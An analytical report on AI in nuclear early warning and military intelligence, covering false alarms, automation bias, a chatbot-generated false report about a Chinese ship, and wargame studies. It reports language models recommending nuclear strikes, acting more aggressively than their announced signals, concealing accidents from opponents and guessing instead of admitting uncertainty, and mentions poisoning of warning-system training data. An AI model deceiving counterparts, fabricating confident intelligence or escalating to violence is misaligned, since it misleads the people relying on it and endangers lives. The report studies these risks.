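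Forden and colleagues reconstructed the probable cause. The sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana were almost exactly in line, which can happen near the autumn equinox, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight straight into the sensor. The satellite viewed the missile fields from a low angle, which its designers had chosen to keep sunlight out. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting, which is consistent with this explanation. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that the same reflection would not affect both.

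Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, finds the danger in the Petrov incident "somewhat exaggerated", although Petrov is often credited with preventing a nuclear war. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and there is no evidence that it was thinking of acting on this one. Even if Soviet leaders had believed the alarm, they would first have issued a preliminary command that made it technically possible to send a launch order, and would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Petrov's report helped, but other people would probably have recognized the error without it.

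That reassurance may not apply to Russia today. Since 2020 Russian doctrine has allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig suspects the provision is partly meant to keep opponents guessing. But if Russia did launch on warning, it would lose the protection of waiting for an explosion before retaliating. Podvig warned in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) that a country with such a policy might have little or no time to recognize a false alarm, let alone correct it.

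The 1995 alarm involved a real rocket, a Black Brant XII that scientists launched on January 25 from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar, its speed, altitude and the parts it dropped looked like those of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the route that land-based American missiles would take to Moscow. An attacker might set off a nuclear explosion along that route to blind the radars before the main strike. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators.

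Forden and colleagues think the reassurance came from satellites, which were watching the missile fields in the United States and had detected no launches. They did not cover the oceans, so Russia could not rule out an attack by submarines. The alert reportedly ended after about ten minutes. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase" to talk to his commanders. Podvig, who accepted in 2000 that Yeltsin was involved, now doubts the story because no knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that Yeltsin only received a demonstration of the suitcase the following day.

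### How much to believe an alarm

How much an officer should believe an alarm depends on the quality of the sensor and on how likely an attack was beforehand, which statisticians call the prior, or base rate. The real rates are secret or unknown, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand.

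Suppose an attack occurs on one day in a million, and a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and correctly gives no alarm on 99.9 percent of quiet days. Over a billion days, it would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and give about a million false alarms. The chance that an alarm meant a real attack would therefore be only about 0.1 percent.

If a second sensor were just as accurate and its errors were independent of the first one's, both would detect about 980 of the 1,000 attacks, and both would give a false alarm on the same day about 1,000 times. Two alarms together would mean about a 50 percent chance of an attack. But if the second sensor erred in 10 percent of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because the same computer fault affected both, they would agree on a false alarm 100,000 times, and two alarms would mean only about a 1 percent chance of an attack.

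| What the officer has | Chance of a real attack in quiet times (prior of one in a million) | Chance of a real attack in a crisis (prior of one in a thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two alarms, with the second sensor wrong in 10% of the first's false alarms | 1% | 91% |

The sensors are equally good in both columns, but an alarm that an officer could reasonably dismiss in quiet times would have about an even chance of being real in a crisis. This reasoning is sound if the chance of an attack really has risen a thousandfold. If frightened leaders only think it has, they will believe that an alarm that is almost certainly false has an even chance of being real.

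Past officers judged alarms partly by how likely an attack seemed. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, they were skeptical in November 1979 partly because tensions were low. Tensions were much higher when Petrov's alarm came, but he still considered a surprise attack unlikely.

Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also had independent evidence on submarine-launched missiles, because they received data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD. The faulty chip in 1980 could corrupt only the NORAD messages, so officers could compare them with the direct data.

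### What AI could improve

Raising a sensor's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed launches, and lowering it does the opposite. Software that extracts more information from the same data could reduce both errors. Agahi describes a program Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones.

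Such software could give leaders far fewer false alarms and better reason to believe a real one. Suppose it cut each sensor's false alarms in the example to one day in ten thousand and still detected 99 percent of attacks. In quiet times, one alarm would then mean about a 1 percent chance of an attack, and two independent alarms would mean about a 99 percent chance.

AI could also combine information that people now have to collect from different places. Many of the 32 experts Shaw, Williams and colleagues interviewed for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (2025) expected more sensors and better data fusion to make warnings more reliable. In 1995, a system that compared radar tracks with announced launches could have matched the Black Brant to Norway's notice, if someone had entered the notice. Agahi adds that AI could look for odd readings that reveal a faulty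 sensor.

Faster processing might leave more time for checking. Officers needed almost six minutes to dismiss the 1979 alarm, and in Blair's timeline the president has at most seven minutes to decide. But experts at a workshop described in *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) feared that quick AI analysis might encourage leaders to decide faster. They also wanted governments to compare AI with simpler ways to gain time or reduce errors, including changes in doctrine.

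The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 support that request. The sensor data was correct in both cases, so a better classifier of that data would not have prevented either alarm. NORAD dealt with the causes by building a separate test center, changing its message format and adding ordinary error checks.

### What AI could make worse

In the same example, the two-sensor rule could become much less reliable if one AI model interpreted both sensors' data. Suppose again that AI reduces each sensor's false alarms to one day in ten thousand, but the shared model makes the second sensor err in 10 percent of the first one's false alarms. When both sensors raise an alarm in quiet times, the chance of a real attack is then about 9 percent, compared with 50 percent for the older, less accurate but independent sensors. Agreement between the improved sensors would be stronger evidence of an attack than before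 only if they shared fewer than one in a hundred false alarms.

The improved pair would still give fewer joint false alarms than the older sensors with a 10 percent overlap, so AI would not always make matters worse. The result depends on how independent the existing sensors are, which outsiders do not know.

Shaw and colleagues propose a "multi-model rule", under which several different AI models would vote on a warning. This would help if the models made different mistakes. Models that learned from the same data could easily make the same mistakes, and adding more of them would then create false confidence. Engineers would have to measure both each model's failure rate and how often the models fail together.

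Combining data can also remove clues that an alarm is false. Officers doubted the 1980 alarms partly because the numbers made no sense and differed between command posts. A program that merged the conflicting messages into one estimate could have hidden both problems. A well-designed program would flag the disagreement and let officers look at the original data.

Training data is another difficulty because there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack. Developers would have to rely on synthetic data, meaning records of simulated attacks. One of the experts Shaw and colleagues interviewed called for great care in creating and checking such data. A model might learn to recognize simulated attacks but miss a real one that looked different. Testing it on more simulated attacks from the same source would not reveal the problem.

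Even the examples of harmless events may be incomplete. Forden and colleagues noted in 2000 that American satellites sent only about half a percent of their infrared data to the ground and discarded the rest in orbit. Russia sent down nearly everything and so built up a detailed record of natural false signals. Such a record would be valuable for training, but it would not have helped in 1983, when the satellites were new and the reflection was rare. The Black Brant was also much larger than earlier rockets from the same site. Its speed and altitude resembled a Trident's, so a classifier that relied on those measures might well have called it a Trident too.

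Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop placed early warning among the lower-risk uses of AI, apparently with older, rule-based software in mind. They also concluded that AI is most dangerous when the stakes are high, real data are scarce and people have little chance to check the result. Using machine learning to determine within minutes whether a nuclear attack has begun closely fits that description, so the two conclusions are not easy to reconcile.

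Bad data can enter a system by accident, as in 1979, or because someone put it there. An intruder could plant misleading examples in a model's training data or feed false signals to the finished system, perhaps to provoke a war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that such attacks could distort early-warning analysis and could spread unnoticed because large models are opaque.

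A model can also be far too confident even when its sensors work properly. Suppose developers train one on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events. The model will learn, in effect, to expect an attack half the time. If the single sensor in the first example raised an alarm, the model would report a 99.9 percent chance of an attack. With a prior of one in a million, the correct figure is 0.1 percent. Engineers can correct for this, but they need an estimate of how likely a nuclear attack was before the alarm. That estimate has to come from judgments about politics and intentions because it can't be derived from sensor records, and Agahi doubts that AI systems will have the necessary context.

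More reliable warning systems may weaken one safeguard against false alarms, which is operators' distrust of their equipment. Podvig thinks Soviet operators avoided mistakes partly because they knew their equipment was unreliable and treated its alarms with suspicion. Officers who had worked for years with an excellent AI system would have less reason to doubt it, and automation bias could make them trust it more than its record justified. Its false alarms would be rare, but officers would be more likely to believe them. For this reason, the Federation of American Scientists wants the military to test such systems together with their operators, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure.

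## What a human in the loop can and cannot prevent

Governments usually respond to worries about nuclear AI by promising human control, which can mean three different things. It can mean that no weapon fires unless an authorized person orders it. It can mean that this person has enough time and information to judge whether the order is right. Or it can mean that the person can check the machine's output against evidence that did not pass through the machine.

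Authority over a launch is easier to write into a law or a diplomatic pledge than time or information, but a leader can have that authority without enough of either. In Blair's timeline, the president alone decides, yet has at most seven minutes and knows only what the warning system and its officers report. Petrov had no power to launch anything, but he was well placed to doubt the alarm because he knew his satellites were unreliable.

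Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 intelligence summaries and ten contain a serious mistake. A human in the loop who checks the summaries against the original intercepts and photographs might catch nine of the ten. Another who reads only the summaries will catch the mistakes that look odd on the page, perhaps one of the ten. Adding more reviewers who read only the summaries would hardly help, because a mistake that looks plausible to one of them will usually look plausible to the rest.

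### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The report's central claim came from a chatbot, and the military began planning to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed this in September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

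Four unnamed people who knew about the episode told CNN that an analyst at Special Operations Command, the headquarters for American special forces, had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest and asked a chatbot about it. The intelligence had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, according to Menon (2026) in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (such as intercepted communications) and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which the military distributed. Schuler (2026) points out in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like any other intelligence product.

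Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the boarding was due to start, officials "dug deeper" into the report, according to CNN's account as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the military called off the operation. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the error, but according to CNN's own wording the officials found it, and as far as anyone has reported, the analyst never noticed it.

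CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. It is also not known exactly what the analyst asked or why the officials looked again. Nobody has said whether a supervisor checked the report before it went out. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate, but that their letter added no details about the operation.

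One of CNN's sources probably overstated the danger in saying that the report "almost started a war". In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding at sea during a regional war would have been more dangerous than a search in port, since someone might have resisted or a Chinese warship might have been nearby. Still, the most likely result was a serious diplomatic incident, as The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* predicts.

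The commanders had full authority over the operation throughout, and at least enough time to plan an interception and send up aircraft. But they lacked independence, because they were working from a report whose main finding came from a chatbot, and they apparently did not know this. Shanahan had feared almost exactly this unlabeled spread of machine-written text.

*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) presents the episode as a textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Automation bias may explain the analyst's mistake, although CNN's account does not show whether the analyst had any contrary evidence. It doesn't explain the commanders' mistake, because they could not have trusted a machine too much if they did not know that one was involved. A course on the faults of chatbots would not have helped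 them, but a note on the report saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People miss a problem because the machine did not report it, or they follow the machine's bad advice despite evidence against it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), a laboratory study in which students carried out a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that monitored the instruments. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. Students also followed the aid's wrong recommendations when accurate instruments showed the opposite.

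Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in a national security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They tested 9,000 adults in nine countries whose AI industries varied widely in size. The participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system. How people used the advice depended heavily on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to reject the machine's advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little and leveled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's supposed competence also affected how people used the advice.

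If soldiers behave like these participants, the riskiest time is soon after a military introduces a new tool, when most users have tried it but few understand it. The Pentagon's plan to give three million people access to leading models would put many of them at that stage at once. However, the study predates those models, and people may have become better or worse at judging AI advice since then.

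*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook, Daniel Holman and colleagues, describes two experiments on simulated life-or-death decisions. Participants saw a quick series of images of enemies and civilians, then had to identify one of them from memory as an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot gave its opinion before they made a final choice. The participants did not know that the robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with them, they changed their minds in roughly two-thirds of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance.

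The participants had some reason to listen to the adviser, which makes that result less damning. They were unsure of an image they only half remembered, and they had no way to find out that the adviser was useless. An officer new to an AI system may be in much the same position. The officer can see whether the advice is confident, but would need a record of past cases to know whether it is good.

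None of the three studies tested officers who handle nuclear warnings. Such officers have training, colleagues and written procedures, which ought to make them more careful than students or survey participants. But they also work under far more pressure, and because almost all the alarms they see are false, they learn little from experience about how a real attack would look. The studies show that ordinary people often defer to machines when they should not, but the results cannot be used to estimate how often a missile-warning crew would do the same.

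### How often models guess

Deference to a model would do less harm if the model reported when it had no reliable answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives leading models difficult factual questions and measures each model's "hallucination rate". This is the share of the questions it fails to answer correctly where it guesses instead of declining to answer.

A rate of 50 percent does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. Suppose an analyst asks each of three imaginary models 100 questions. Each model can answer 60 correctly, but they differ in how often they guess at the other 40.

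| Model | Guesses when it does not know | Wrong answers to 100 questions | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 20 | 25% |
| Model B | 10% | 4 | 6% |
| Model C | 5% | 2 | 3% |

All three models would have the same overall accuracy score, but the analyst could rely on an answer from Model C far more than on one from Model A. A military that chose its models by that score could easily end up with one that rarely declines to answer, even when it is likely to be wrong.

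This kind of test measures factual recall. An analyst usually gives the model documents to work from, which should reduce invented facts, but the model can still easily misread them, as may have happened with the ship's manifest. The military could have told its chatbot to answer "unknown" when the evidence was thin, but whether it did is not public.

### Speed and review in the Iran war

The US military's main AI system for finding targets is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It takes in more than 179 streams of data, according to the journalist Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 a day afterward. On the first day of the war with Iran, the United States hit more than 1,000 targets. Military Times, citing *The Washington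 Post*, reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates that day.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each could have received more than 86 seconds of human attention, because many people can review at once and planners may have studied many of the targets for years. If each target needed half an hour of one person's time, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Five thousand would take more than 300 people. Review suffers when a military adds targets without adding reviewers, because there is less time for each one. The speed of the software does not by itself make review careless.

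More targets can also mean more mistakes, even if the software is as accurate as before. Suppose 1 percent of proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch nine out of ten of these. At 1,000 targets a day, one wrong target gets through each day. At 5,000, five get through, and if the reviewers have to hurry and catch only seven out of ten, 15 do.

Reports about Israel's war in Gaza suggest that human review can amount to little. A person formally approved each strike, but the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected members of Hamas, even though as many as 10 percent of its identifications were wrong. Keating cites this as a case of people relying too heavily on AI.

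The best-known mistake of the Iran war is the strike on an elementary school in Minab on the first day. Nobody seriously disputes that a missile hit the school and killed many children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed, and Keating gives a total of more than 150 dead, most of them children.

The likely cause is known only from leaks and press reports. People briefed on the preliminary findings of the military's inquiry told CNN that US Central Command had derived the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. According to The Decoder, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that investigators had found two main failures. Someone had missed an analyst's note about the site, and computer systems did not share information. These accounts fit together, since a note in one system would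 not correct an old record in another.

Accounts differ on whether AI played any part in choosing the target. The senators' letter refers to public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated map data, but IANS notes that nothing the senators released independently establishes this. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military leaders who said the Revolutionary Guard complex in Minab would have been a "deliberate target", which planners choose in advance from intelligence and satellite images, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. This account is plausible, but it does not rule out that Maven passed the old coordinates along or put the site on the first day's target list. Military Times reports that officials still have not said whether a person verified the target.

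On either account, a reviewer who checked the target against the same old record would have found that it matched. A recent satellite photograph or the missing note could have revealed the school. Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation, according to *Bloomberg*. That should catch some outdated records, but the system is still checking itself, so people need a source of information outside it.

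The public dispute over military AI has mostly been about how much authority AI should have. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contract with Anthropic and turned to OpenAI after Anthropic refused to remove limits on the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Weapons that fire without a human decision are a serious concern, but a ban on them would not have affected the planned boarding of the Chinese ship, which would have gone ahead on human orders.

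### Would people have done better without AI?

Intelligence officers made terrible mistakes long before chatbots, and the accusation against the *Yinhe* is one of many. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming program at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not ask where their data came from or explain how uncertain it was. She thinks AI makes this worse because "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" while seeing less of the data behind it.

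That is an expert's judgment, and there is no public data comparing the error rates of intelligence reports written with and without AI. AI may well make the average report more accurate by finding documents a tired analyst would have missed. The ship episode is a single case that became public because it went wrong, so it can't settle the question.

There is better reason to think that AI errors are harder to catch than that they are more common. Readers used to be able to spot an analyst who didn't understand the subject by clumsy writing and missing references, but a chatbot removes both signs. If several offices use the same model, they may also make the same mistake, and a commander who hears it from all of them will take it for confirmation. Some models may also favor escalation in their advice, which would skew their mistakes in that direction. The military has no common way of catching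 these errors. CNN found that different organizations use different systems and safety procedures, and its sources described similar mistakes before this one.

The other defense of current practice is that people did stop the boarding, which is evidence that human review can work. But conditions were favorable, because the officials had time and access to the intelligence behind the report, and commanders could call off the operation until the boarding party was on deck. Nobody outside the military knows how many false reports went through unnoticed, so one success is weak evidence of how often review succeeds.

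Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, said after the episode that AI creates risks when speed takes precedence over verification (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*). In a missile attack, there may be hardly any time for verification, whatever the policy, and a president could not send someone to reread the raw data.

Most of a nuclear crisis would be slower than that. Before anyone launched a missile, leaders might spend days reading reports about an opponent's troop movements, submarines and intentions, and deciding whether to raise the alert. Analysts are also most likely to use language models for this work. Suppose a chatbot wrongly concluded that China was moving nuclear warheads to its missile bases. American officials might have hours to check the claim against satellite images and intercepts, as long as someone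 told them it came from a chatbot and they had not already used the time to put their own forces on alert.

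## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

An analyst who asks a chatbot what an opponent's troop movements mean may well go on to ask how to respond. If the model tends to recommend force, its answer could push a nervous government toward escalation. There is no public record of a model advising a government in a nuclear crisis, so researchers test models in simulated ones. The results vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of nuclear use every time it faced a deadline in one set of games, but almost never chose to use a nuclear weapon in a large set of multiple-choice questions. The design of the tests probably explains most of that gap.

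### Early experiments, with and without people

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put eight copies of one language model in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, each copy could send messages and choose up to three other actions from a list of 27 that ran from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. A separate model summarized the consequences before the next day began. The researchers did not tell the models that this was a simulation. They tested five models from three starting points (peace, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

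Every model escalated at first, and none had significantly de-escalated by the end. All of them built up their armed forces, even when the game started in peace. Nuclear strikes were rare in most models. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one, and strikes made up about 0.2 percent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. For GPT-4-Base the figure was about 7 percent, and its stated reason for one strike was "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

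A government is unlikely to choose a raw model as an adviser, but Rivera and colleagues still worry about how the raw model behaved, because users can undo a model's safety training fairly easily. They suspect that models escalate because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts grow than about how they wind down, but they did not test this. They also had no human players, so their point that people tend to be more cautious relies on similar but different wargames.

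*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in a wargame that had no nuclear options. The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The game was set near Taiwan in 2026, where small Chinese militia boats faced an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. The teams first recommended rules for opening fire. Then a new AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams recommended a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, each simulating whole teams of experts.

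For 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts in how often it chose the action. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less.

This study found mixed evidence on whether models are more aggressive than people, although Payne, whose own tournament came two years later, cites it as showing that they were significantly more aggressive. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered directly, they were less aggressive than the experts. When they first wrote out a discussion among the team members, they became more aggressive and came closer to the experts, while GPT-4o tended to be more aggressive than the experts.

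The simulated experts hardly ever disagreed in their discussions, a pattern that Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every team member as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team did. GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. It may have given more weight to the top priority, which was to protect American lives.

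### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the most detailed experiment so far, *AI Arms and Influence*, in February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had more nuclear weapons and the other had a bigger army. Each pair of models played each other six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

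A turn works like this:

1. Each model assesses the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own judgment.
2. It predicts what the opponent will do next.
3. It announces what it intends to do (the signal) and separately chooses what it will really do (the action).
4. The game reveals both actions at once and shifts territory toward the side that chose the more forceful one.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 options: eight concessions, a return to the starting positions, and 21 steps from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number, such as 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for an attack on the enemy's capital and population centers. The models were given only the descriptions, not the numbers, so they had to work out which options were more dangerous.

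The game also includes accidents. Any action from nuclear signaling upward has a 5 to 15 percent chance of moving up one to three rungs, and only the side that took the action learns that the rise was accidental. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider telling the opponent about them, but no model did.

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The other nine could run for up to 40 turns. Wins in the table do not include games that a model played against itself.

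| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached rung 450 (limited nuclear use) or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached rung 850 (threat against cities) or higher | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| All-out nuclear attacks | None | 2, both through accidents | 1, chosen |
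| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. It reached rung 450 in all of its games with a deadline, compared with 17 percent of its games without one, in which it lost to every other model it faced. In a race for mineral deposits that ended on turn 15, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", fired a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

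Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low. Once it reached the nuclear levels of escalation, its actions were more forceful than its signals in well over half of cases. Its opponents could see a record of this but failed to adjust. Gemini was hard to predict at every level.

Across more than 600 decisions, no model chose any of the eight concessions. Nuclear threats and strikes also did little to make opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 actions Payne counted at the nuclear signaling level or above.

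### What the 95 percent counts

The most widely quoted figure from the tournament is 95 percent, usually given as the share of games in which models used nuclear weapons. In one passage, the paper gives 95 percent as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signaling, for example by announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In another, it gives 95 percent as the share with "tactical nuclear use", meaning that at least one side reached rung 450 or higher. Both figures correspond to 20 of the 21 games. The exception in the second count seems to be GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns and never went beyond signaling.

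The count of "tactical nuclear use" includes some threats. Rungs 450, 575 and 725 are nuclear strikes of increasing size, but 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities, and a side that only made such a threat would still be counted as having used nuclear weapons. Payne mentions three occasions when a country made a strategic threat without suffering the full losses or making the full gains of nuclear war, apparently because nobody had yet used a weapon. If those came from three separate games in which no strike followed, nuclear weapons were actually used in 17 games, which is still about four in five.

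At least one side reached rung 450, the threshold for nuclear use, in nearly every game. A game counts as nuclear if either side does this once, so the share of games makes nuclear use look more routine than it was. Leaving out each game's last turn, Payne counts 28 choices at rung 450 or above, out of roughly 600.

All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model chose it only once. Gemini did so on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it was told that the enemy was about to launch and that whoever struck first would probably survive. The other two cases involved GPT-5.2 and resulted from the accident rule. In one game, it chose a final warning, which an accident turned into an attack on cities. In the other, it had already decided to fire several tactical weapons, in strikes it called "strictly limited" to military targets, before an accident escalated them. Some of the paper's footnotes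 say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main results show that it did not.

### Nuclear questions with fixed answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler method. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 short scenarios. About half are crises that could escalate, and the rest are about arms control, building nuclear weapons, or stopping another state from building them. The researchers swapped in different countries and added sentences to turn these into 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models, five times per model, producing about 380,000 answers.

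In the crisis scenarios, the model advises a nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. A model that answered at random would choose one of the two nuclear options 40 percent of the time. The tested models did so in 8 percent (Baidu's ERNIE 4.5) to 23 percent (Zhipu's GLM-4.7) of answers, and almost all of these were threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use, while Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it most often, in 1.9 percent of answers. Gemini was also the model most likely to choose no escalation, so an average aggressiveness score would have hidden its most dangerous answers.

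The models were often inconsistent. All five answers to the same crisis prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time, and in about a quarter of cases they were split between nuclear and non-nuclear options. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least consistent. For 23 percent of prompts, its five answers ranged from no escalation to a nuclear option, so two officers who asked it the same question could get opposite advice without knowing it.

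The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. Across all models, the nuclear options made up 31 percent of answers for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and just under 10 percent for the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it cannot separate knowledge of a country's doctrine from prejudice about the country.

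Alarming language had a smaller effect. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that a state's survival was at stake and that some officials wanted a strategic nuclear strike. These additions significantly raised the rate of nuclear answers in three of the eight models, by four to eight percentage points. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 13 to 17 percent.

### The language of the prompt

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether translating a prompt could change a model's decision. The prompt describes a board game in which two countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. The model advises Alpha in the final round, after nine rounds that Touchent wrote in advance. A launch destroys Beta, which cannot retaliate, and wins the game at once. The prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect the model "to WIN" and does not mention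 civilians or ethics.

Touchent tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, 30 times for each combination of language and situation. The table gives the launch rates for four of the models, first in English and then in Japanese.

| | Alpha is losing | The score is tied | Alpha is far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, 90% | 93%, 17% | 40%, 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
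| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 53%, 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 97% |

The last column is the most troubling because Alpha would win without a launch, yet GPT-5.2 still destroyed Beta in nearly every run. Using Japanese made a large difference only for models that sometimes chose not to launch in English, and other languages could make a launch more likely. When Alpha was far ahead, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53 percent of runs in English and in every run in French and Portuguese.

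To find out why, Touchent kept the English prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent concludes that the language of the reasoning matters more than the language of the question. But the model had launched in only 40 percent of runs when given the original English prompt without such an instruction. Telling it to write out its analysis in English, as a careful user might, more than doubled the rate.

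In Japanese, Claude often mentioned moral costs and civilian deaths. It did so less often in English, where it launched in one of the 13 runs that contained such language and in 11 of the 17 that did not. Touchent suggests that the memory of the atomic bombings, present in Japanese writing, influences the model's reasoning. That is plausible but hard to prove, especially since the models almost never mentioned Hiroshima. Claude Opus 4.6's wording when it translated the prompts may also have contributed to the difference.

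### From a game to an adviser

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, which makes it possible to compare the tests themselves.

| Test | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Payne's tournament, no deadline | 17% of games (some may be threats only) |
| Payne's tournament, with a deadline | 100% of games (some may be threats only) |
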